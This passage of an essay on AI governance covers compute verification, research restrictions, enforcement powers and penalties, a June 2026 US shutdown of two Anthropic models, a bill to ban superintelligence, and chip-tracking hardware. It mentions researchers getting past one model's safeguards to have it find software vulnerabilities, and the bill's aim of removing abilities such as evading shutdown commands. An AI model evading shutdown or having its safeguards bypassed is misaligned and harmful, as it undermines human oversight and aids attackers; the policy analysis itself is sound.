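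The privacy rules would still be difficult to enforce, because inspectors who cannot prove that a company has deleted a model's weights also cannot prove that a government has deleted its copy of a conversation. It would be safer never to give inspectors the text. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a design in which inspectors receive only hashes, which are short codes that commit a company to its records without revealing them, while a secure environment checks random samples. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests preventing misuse through safety filters and access controls on every run, which might make it unnecessary to monitor users' chats. It is still unclear whether such designs can withstand a determined state.

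### Restricting research

Because better algorithms weaken training limits, Barnett thinks governments would probably need to restrict some research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. The MIRI agreement would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make compliance harder to verify, such as better methods of training a model across many small, scattered clusters. Scher and colleagues want to keep the restrictions as narrow as possible, with explicit exemptions for safe, specialised work such as self-driving cars. They cite existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research as experience to draw on.

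They expect verification to be practical because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Barnett points out that the small number of researchers also makes secret programmes easier to detect, because people would notice if leading researchers stopped publishing and changed jobs.

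The interviews would not need a large staff. If the body interviewed 20,000 researchers twice a year, and each interview took two officials a full day including preparation, the work would take 80,000 working days a year, or about 360 interviewers. Even 50,000 researchers would need only about 900. The interviews would be a considerable imposition on the researchers, who would have to account regularly to officials for their ideas, and they might include a mathematician with no access to chips.

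The treaty's other check is on the code used in training runs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. An unfamiliar algorithm in such a run would be evidence of forbidden research, and inspectors could find it without having to question anyone. Because a whitelist is a fixed rule, it leaves officials less discretion than a general duty not to advance AI. But somebody has to decide what goes on it, and a harmless new method would be illegal at that scale until it was approved. The check would not cover runs below 10²² FLOP.

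Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to take part, and states may be no more willing to open classified research programmes to inspection than military data centres. Barnett notes that this reluctance is a problem even if no secret programme exists, because other governments would still need to be sure that none does.

In the United States, restrictions on what researchers may publish would also face court challenges. Federal law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, but the government has rarely tested that rule in court. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed much the same information. AI research would be harder to suppress, since far more people work on it and most of the basic ideas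 are already public.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and makes companies publish their research. Its designers hope this will slow research, because a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can read about. They would also have regulators ban practices that look dangerous. When a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed criminal penalties for spreading new AI knowledge, with security clearances for researchers, one of the plan's designers was open to the idea if the political will existed. But he or she worried that, besides the usual objections to restricting speech, such a policy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims.

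Secrecy between two governments has another weakness. If American and Chinese officials were both present in the laboratories, as the commenter proposed, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm. A second commenter observed that each could then break the treaty by secretly running the algorithm, using what it had learned through the treaty.

Regulators may not be able to slow research much in either case. A sceptical commenter in the same discussion imagined an American agency with 200 staff, which could at most double in size each year, trying to judge whether an Indian company's training method was dangerous while also handling complaints about bias and the environment. By the time the agency persuaded the president to act, everyone had copied the method. The commenter guessed that rules on algorithms could slow progress at most twofold, and thought governments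 would do far better controlling chips and factories, which are physical objects. The difficulty the commenter described is real, because an improvement in algorithms often looks like a small change to a product until several companies have built on it.

### When AI systems do the research

All of these rules assume that people do the research. AI companies are racing to automate it, and Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Barnett expects rules aimed at human researchers to become far less effective once that happens.

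Suppose an eight-chip server could run 20 copies of a capable research model around the clock. Together they would work 3,360 hours a week, as many as 84 people working 40 hours each. An official could still interview the server's owner, but the owner might know little about the research and would be only one of thousands of people with similar machines. The MIRI agreement's interviews are practical because they cover a small, identifiable group, but the people to interview would no longer be so few or so easy to identify.

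The damage would probably be partial, with interviews and bans on publication weakened most. Most new ideas in AI need testing, often in experiments on large numbers of chips, and one participant in the Plan A discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on compute. Eighty-four tireless researchers with eight chips could test few of their ideas, so limits on chips would still slow them down. The whitelist would also still work for any run that inspectors could see, because it doesn't matter who wrote the code.

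To prevent automated research, an oversight body has to control inference. In Plan A's scenario, the governments agree that AIs released to the public should be bad at AI research, and the plan relies on monitoring to catch people who use legal AIs for it anyway. The monitoring software would have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary programming and statistics, which often look similar, so false alarms would be common. The controls would then affect every programmer who uses an AI assistant, far more people than the tens of thousands of researchers. Barnett's advice to stop before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research therefore makes sense even for people who mainly care about civil liberties.

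### Bostrom's limit case

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the source of the surveillance collar described earlier, discusses how far this could go. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far humanity has drawn mostly good balls and some whose effects are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anyone could have made them from household materials.

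The hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually produce a technology that makes devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in some basic way. At present, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has a limited ability to solve global problems collectively, and people have very varied motives. If one person in a million wanted to use the technology, that would be about 8,000 people, and a police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss about eight. Ordinary policing would stop far fewer, because it mostly catches people after they act.

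This is why Bostrom considers monitoring everyone. He calculates that a system costing about $140 per person per year could cover the world for less than 1% of global output. The total would be roughly $1.1 trillion a year, which was under 1% of 2019 output at purchasing-power parity and slightly over 1% at market exchange rates. Bostrom thinks the cost might fall to $140 as technology gets cheaper, but the figure is not an estimate from a working system.

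As with chatbots, the number of staff needed would depend on how many false alarms there were. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year and an officer took five minutes to clear each alarm, clearing all eight billion would take about 420,000 officers. At one false alarm per person per week, it would take about 22 million.

Bostrom does not recommend building the system now, and accepts the most serious objection to it, that it could help a despotic government entrench itself. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian states have been unstable partly because their people and leaders could see freer and richer countries elsewhere, a comparison that would disappear under a world government. A monitoring system that could stop every bomb-maker would also be able to stop every dissident. Avoiding one permanent catastrophe could therefore cause another, and nobody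 can confidently estimate the probability of either.

Another objection is that the collars do not restrain the people who run them. A state that wanted the black-ball technology for itself could order its officers to look away, so universal monitoring would also need some form of effective world government, as Bostrom recognises. The argument also depends on the existence of a technology this cheap, destructive and hard to defend against, which nobody has shown. If being unable to rule it out were reason enough, that would justify monitoring everyone for as long as people kept inventing things.

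Frontier AI is not yet a black ball in Bostrom's sense, because building it still takes many scarce chips and a lot of electricity. A dangerous model that anyone could download and run at home would come much closer. By then, a government might not need the surveillance collar to monitor much of the population. People who plan their work, finances and politics with an AI already send much of what a collar would record to a data centre, and a government that could read all inference would have access to it.

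## Powers to compel, punish and shut down

An oversight body that could see every chip in the country still could not stop a forbidden training run if nobody would turn the machines off. It also needs coercive powers, which require far fewer staff than inspection. A few lawyers can draft a licence requirement, and a legislature can raise a maximum fine tenfold by changing one number.

### From reporting duties to armed force

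The table lists the powers from mildest to harshest and shows who would normally use each one in a country like the United States.

| Power | Who would use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports | Regulator | The MIRI agreement's chip register |
| Enter premises | Regulator, sometimes with a court warrant | The NRC's resident inspectors |
| Grant or refuse licences | Regulator | BIS export licences |
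| Fine | Regulator or court | EU fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| Order a shutdown | Regulator, with appeal to a court | NRC orders to reactor owners |
| Seize equipment | Police, with a court order | Seizures of smuggled chips |
| Arrest and imprison | Police, prosecutors and courts | Prosecutions of chip smugglers |
| Impose sanctions and visa bans | Governments | UN sanctions on North Korea |
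| Sabotage | Intelligence agencies | Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges |
| Use armed force | Armed forces | The 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites |

A compute regulator would probably hold the first five powers itself and rely on other bodies for the rest, but American courts limit even those five. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry. It exempted industries with a long history of close regulation, such as alcohol and firearms, but data centres have no such history. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot fine someone for securities fraud without a jury trial. The same rule might apply to a regulator that wanted to fine an AI company for lying about a training run. BIS has agents who can make arrests, but it still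 needs prosecutors and judges to put anyone in prison.

A regulator that borrows enforcement powers from the police and courts can stay small, because those institutions already exist. Borrowing also gives people outside the regulator a chance to refuse its requests. The drawback is that the regulator's threats are credible only to the extent that others are willing to carry them out.

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, sets out an influential theory of how a regulator should move between such powers. Its "enforcement pyramid" has persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the tip, its permanent loss. The regulator starts at the base, moves up only if the firm won't cooperate, and comes back down once the firm does. The width of each layer represents how often the regulator uses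 it, so most cases are resolved by persuasion.

A regulator needs intermediate penalties because firms don't believe disproportionate threats. No government would close Google for filing a chip register late, and Google knows that, so a regulator whose only penalty was closure couldn't make Google file on time. The power to close a firm also matters, because a firm is more likely to listen to a polite request from a regulator that could eventually close it.

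Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and escalates to harsher measures, depends on having time to escalate. A site with 1,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under twelve days, so if a regulator sent a letter and allowed two weeks for a reply, the run could finish before the reply was due. Braithwaite treats starting with persuasion as a presumption that a serious enough danger can override. A compute regulator would need an emergency power to stop chips first and hear objections afterwards. It could still use the pyramid for broken cameras, late registers and other minor breaches, which would probably make up nearly all of its cases.

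### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker, in "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach" (1968), treated offenders as people who weigh what they gain against what they expect to lose. If G is the gain from an offence, p the chance that the authorities detect and punish it, and F the penalty, then the offence doesn't pay when

p × F > G

Suppose a company would gain $1 billion from a secret training run and has a 10% chance of getting caught. The penalty must exceed $1 billion ÷ 0.1, or $10 billion, to deter it. If the authorities confiscate the $1 billion, that counts towards the total, so a fine of just over $9 billion is enough.

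Because only the product of p and F matters, a body with few inspectors can compensate with large penalties. The table applies this to 1,000 declared sites, assuming the same illustrative staffing as before, random selection of sites, and inspectors who always recognise a violation when they visit.

| Visits a year | Inspectors | Chance of catching a given violator | Penalty needed to deter a $1 billion gain |
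|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1–2 | 1% | $100 billion |
| 100 | 13 | 10% | $10 billion |
| 500 | 67 | 50% | $2 billion |
| 1,000 | 133 | 100% | $1 billion |

A tenfold increase in the penalty could therefore replace 120 inspectors. Higher penalties work best against large companies with a lot to lose, and five such companies hold over 70% of the world's AI compute.

Existing law doesn't go nearly this far. The EU caps fines at 3% of turnover, so only a company with annual turnover above $333 billion could face a $10 billion fine. For a developer with turnover of $20 billion, the cap is $600 million, which deters only gains of up to $60 million if the chance of detection is 10%.

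Very large penalties also make mistakes expensive. If one inspection in a thousand wrongly found a violation, a body that made 100 visits a year would accuse an innocent owner about once a decade, with $10 billion at stake. Judges would be reluctant to impose such a fine on doubtful evidence, which lowers p and weakens deterrence. Penalties also have to rise with the severity of the offence. If the fine were the same for small and large breaches, a company that had decided to cheat would have no reason to keep its breach small.

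Fines set this way would not deter some offenders. A start-up with $200 million cannot lose more than that, so at a 10% chance of detection no fine will deter it from seeking a gain above $20 million. The threat of prison helps here, because founders with no money can still be jailed. If a company expected superintelligence to be worth $10 trillion, the penalty at the same chance of detection would have to exceed $100 trillion, which is close to the world's annual output. If the company also thought there was a 50% chance that success would put it beyond anyone's power to punish, the required penalty would double.

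Nobody can fine a state that refuses to pay. The states that matter most here could also retaliate.

The last problem is that no penalty can repair some harms. Becker's approach accepts some offences because preventing all of them would cost more than it was worth. Scher and colleagues reject that trade-off for superintelligence, which they think could lead to human extinction if anyone builds it too early. If they are right, the body has to approve runs in advance and be able to stop them before the offence is complete. It would then need the inspectors that large fines were supposed to replace, at least at the sites capable of the worst violations.

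### The June 2026 shutdown

In June 2026 the United States government took two of the world's most capable AI models offline for 18 days without passing a law or creating an agency. The American company Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

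Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that made it illegal to give any foreign person access to either model without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed (Reuters, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

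Although this was formally a licence requirement, in the lower half of the ladder, it forced Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone, because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time. Its other models kept running.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence, if its product might otherwise reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Officials call this an "is-informed" letter.

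Both grounds stretched existing law. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had advised that using software over the cloud is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The military intelligence regulation covers particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner.

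Very few people had to agree to the letter. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, which he said is CAISI's job. Although CAISI has no power over developers, its parent department evidently does.

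The government has not published its technical case. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Reuters, citing a person close to the company, reported that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

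Congress could only ask questions. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which Rep. Liccardo's office published. They asked whether the department had followed the 2018 act's consultation and public notice requirements, whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and who would decide when the models could return.

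The courts never ruled on the letter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded the government's authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a note from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. A similar dispute arose in 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple help it unlock a terrorism suspect's iPhone. Bernabei and colleagues recount that the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute, so the court never decided whether the government could force Apple to comply.

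A separate case suggests that an 18-day shutdown would end long before a court reached a final judgment. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, blacklisted Anthropic as a security risk to military supply chains after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Five months later, on 30 July, a federal judge was still hearing arguments. The judge eventually found the measures unlawful, as WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported, and described the government's supporting record as "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

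Negotiation ended the shutdown. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign staff, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. He noted in the letter that the company had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day.

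By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and the company may well have offered much of it anyway, but the government got these commitments without having to show a judge that it had the power to ask for them.

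The episode shows that the American state already has considerable power to coerce domestic AI companies. Lutnick needed no chip register, inspectors or technology for switching off chips, because Anthropic obeyed his letter within hours. The company had little choice, since it had filed to sell shares to the public and depended on American customers. The same letter would not have stopped a smuggler, or people using a model whose weights anyone could download.

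Other companies noticed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request but without a public order. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that OpenAI also objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show officials a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company volunteer, Kessler replied that firms now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

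Ayres and Braithwaite expect a severe penalty to work this way, by making requests lower on their pyramid more persuasive. But the pyramid's steps have to be known, and here a company could not tell what would trigger the penalty or how to avoid it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that government control of AI will grow mostly in this informal way. Officials ask to take part in decisions, and developers agree, partly because they fear what would happen if they refused and partly because their own products alarm them.

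BIS extended its reach again in November 2026, when it released a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,840, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule also covers chips already installed if the data centre starts serving such customers later. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously backed a bill to give it this authority, apparently believing that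 it needed one. Unlike the June letter, the rule is public, applies to every company and has a fixed threshold.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would give such powers to a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

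The Department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke or evaded the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a forced dissolution that permanently cancels the company's charter.

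Sanders argues that a handful of technology executives cannot write their own rules when humanity's future is at stake, and compares the industry to a car speeding towards a cliff. Casar warns in a press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that superintelligence could kill countless people, whether in the wrong hands or out of control. Some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill to create the agency. Associated Press considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

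Critics object to the bill's definition of superintelligence. It includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, according to a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) objects that there is no accepted technical or legal test for this. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban, by the sponsors' own account.

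This objection is a good one, because models that prove famous mathematical conjectures and do days of skilled programming already match people across many tasks, and officials would have to decide how many tasks make a "broad range". Their answer could determine whether an engineer was doing ordinary work or committing a crime. The MIRI agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is cruder, but a developer can check it before starting a run. A bill could use a compute threshold for criminal penalties and a looser description of dangerous abilities for licensing decisions. That would leave officials less discretion over criminal penalties, where it matters most.

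Raus also thinks existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft are enough. They may be enough for most harms, but they punish people after the harm is done, so they don't help when the harm is irreparable.

Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns most strongly of politicisation, since a member of the president's cabinet would decide which AI systems could proceed. The blacklisting of Anthropic makes this a reasonable fear. Rasser draws the opposite lesson from June, arguing that without a proper institution, one company's untested claims can lead to the shutdown of another's products, which is already a form of capture. Rasser proposes an agency set up by statute, with emergency powers in proportion to the problem and the same process for every developer. Rasser is right that refusing to create an agency doesn't remove the power to shut products down. But a new department would improve on the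 June letter only if the law limited its discretion, and the sponsors' summary leaves the safety rules for the Department to write.

Dissolution and prison would reach people whom fines do not, but they also have limits. If a company worth $500 billion had a 10% chance of being caught, the threat of dissolution would deter its owners from violations that gained them up to $50 billion, or less if they could sell its chips and buildings afterwards. Investors who expected trillions might still take the risk. The prison term might deter engineers more, since they would share the legal risk but few of the profits.

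### Enforcement between states

US prison sentences cannot stop a laboratory in another country. The bill would make it US policy to seek agreements abroad against superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up with today's frontier in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

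The MIRI agreement would let its members act against countries that refuse to join. Members would begin with export controls on chips, diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, an article on "Protective Actions" would allow measures up to cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, as a last resort, to stop someone from developing superintelligence. The Coalition Technical Body, which would have no saboteurs or soldiers of its own, would supply evidence, and member states would carry out the measures.

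This threat is believable against a small country, because the United States and China together could cut off its chips and, if necessary, destroy its data centres. The agreement is much weaker if one of those two cheats, because each has nuclear weapons and a veto on the Executive Council. The other could still withdraw, restart its own AI projects or attack, but it could do all of that without a treaty.

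Plan A deals with this problem directly by letting each country disable the other's compute, at the price of losing its own. The plan's designers call the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. A country would rationally carry out the threat only if

q × D > L

where D is the damage it expects from the other side's violation, q is its confidence that the violation is real, and L is its own loss of compute. At H100 prices, the roughly 20 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted would cost about $630 billion. The five large American owners' share, about 70%, would be worth some $440 billion. If American officials were 50% sure of a Chinese violation, they would have to expect at least $880 billion of damage to justify losing this hardware, before counting the businesses that run on it. They would probably have to put up with anything smaller.

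The threat is also lopsided. China's 5% share would be worth about $32 billion, so China would lose far less than the United States if the hardware were destroyed. The LessWrong critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that a country whose economy relied less on AI chips might trigger the destruction for an advantage unrelated to safety. It also points out that a dangerous AI project, unlike a missile launch that radar can detect, might show up only as a disagreement among experts. The shares could be more equal by the time anyone adopted Plan A, which would reduce the imbalance but not the difficulty of detection.

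The critique's main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree to ban it. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is meant to settle disagreements without a contest of strength. A member of the AI Futures Project who co-wrote the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design, but still thought transparency plus the mutual threat would improve on the present situation.

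Plan A has the base and tip of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid but little in between. If the two governments could pause one data centre for a week, instead of stopping everything, they would have a penalty that fitted a minor violation. But both sides would use it more readily, and mistaken or malicious uses would probably become more common.

The nuclear system has intermediate steps, but the inspectors do not control them. If the IAEA's inspectors find that a country has broken its agreement, the agency's Board of Governors can demand that it comply, cut off technical help and report it to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that every country must enforce, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

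Sanctions can come long after a breach is found. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, fifteen months later. The Board reported a breach by North Korea in 1993, but the Council imposed sanctions only in 2006, after the country had tested a bomb. An AI project that needed months of computing could finish well within either delay.

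An international compute inspectorate that relied on the Security Council would also have no recourse against the countries it most needed to restrain, since the United States and China can both veto the Council's resolutions. Several governments could agree in advance on sanctions that would start automatically after a finding of breach, so that no single country could block them. This would give the inspectors much more power, but it would also give accused countries more reason to keep them out, much as Iran shut out the IAEA after the 2025 strikes.

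## Replacing inspectors with hardware and software

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features built into or attached to a chip that report, limit or stop its use. Much of their appeal is that they could enforce rules without a vote in the UN Security Council, for example by disabling a chip when its licence runs out. They could act within hours and take over work that would otherwise need thousands of people, but few exist yet in a form that could withstand a hostile government.

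### What is ready and what a treaty would need

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 mechanisms as usable now, usable soon with some engineering, in need of research and development (R&D), or speculative. Four of the six mechanisms it puts at the core of treaty verification still need R&D: counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained, tamper-proof "guarantee" hardware, and off-switches. The other two are controls on the chip supply chain, which partly exist, and physical inspection, which works now but takes the most labour.

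*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch violations without the others. One uses security features in the chips, and two use devices outside the chips, namely taps on network cables and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think that the human layers could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that cheats could probably get round the technical ones until research advances much further. Their analysis is of thousands of chips running for months, so it doesn't cover small hidden clusters.

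The readiness column below follows Ansari, except for network taps, where it follows the gaps that Baker and colleagues list.

| Mechanism | Inspectors' task it takes over | What the overseer learns | What people still do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Visiting buyers to see that chips arrived | Roughly where a chip is, but nothing about its work | Look for chips that stop answering | Soon in software; tamper-resistant versions need R&D |
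| Expiring licence | Returning to switch chips off | How much a chip has computed, but not what | Decide on renewals, check for tampering | Needs R&D |
| Power sensor | Watching whether chips are busy | How hard a site is working, but not on what | Install, seal and test sensors | Now, for rough readings |
| Network tap | Watching for undeclared training | Traffic between chips, which could expose the model itself | Vet and seal the devices | Needs R&D |
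| Re-running samples | Reading logs and code | Whether declared work happened, but not what else did | Guard the computers that do the checking | Needs R&D |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Auditing how a model was made | Which data and how much compute went into a model, but not whether it is dangerous | Test the model | Needs R&D |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Most of the above | Answers to questions agreed in advance | Open a sample of devices, watch the factories | Needs R&D |

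### Checking where a chip is

The location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker fused into it, and the server times the reply. If the round trip takes time t, then

distance ≤ (speed of light × t) ÷ 2

A server can check a chip's location by sending it a new number and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least about 17 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot record the answer in advance, because the number is different each time, and relaying the message to China and back adds delay.

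A slow reply proves little, because a congested network also delays replies from chips that haven't moved. The check can confirm that a chip is about where it should be, but it can't show where a missing one has gone. It is also too coarse for some borders, since a chip in northern Vietnam and one just inside China would reply in nearly the same time. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could use it on a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer the checks while the chip ran in Shenzhen, so someone still has to visit occasionally.

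Ansari reports an estimate that the method would need several dozen servers and cost under $1 million over several years, roughly what BIS spends on three employees in one year. BIS officers carry out a little over a thousand checks a year, while software could check every registered chip daily.

Engineers have already demonstrated chip location verification on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Google's parent company reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as optional software. It estimates a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor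 smuggling*.

Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026, days before its chief executive testified in Congress about smuggling, that it would make some overseas cloud companies use the tool. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about half a percent of the 20 million frontier chips Epoch AI has counted. Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery, though TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply.

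### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Members introduced the bill in May 2025, and a House committee approved it the following March (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, though it was not yet law (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

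Hardware and software might not replace many inspectors. Under a July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), exporters could use signal-delay checks, periodic on-site audits, or an American company's certificate that its chips were all accounted for. The draft would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Companies would do most of the work, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost to the government at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, enough to pay for six or seven people at the Bureau of Industry and Security's spending per employee.

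The chipmakers' trade body opposes the bill. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips. The objection that the mechanisms are untested and may be infeasible looks weak, given the demonstrations and Nvidia's own product. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That article summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests to confirm Foster's account.

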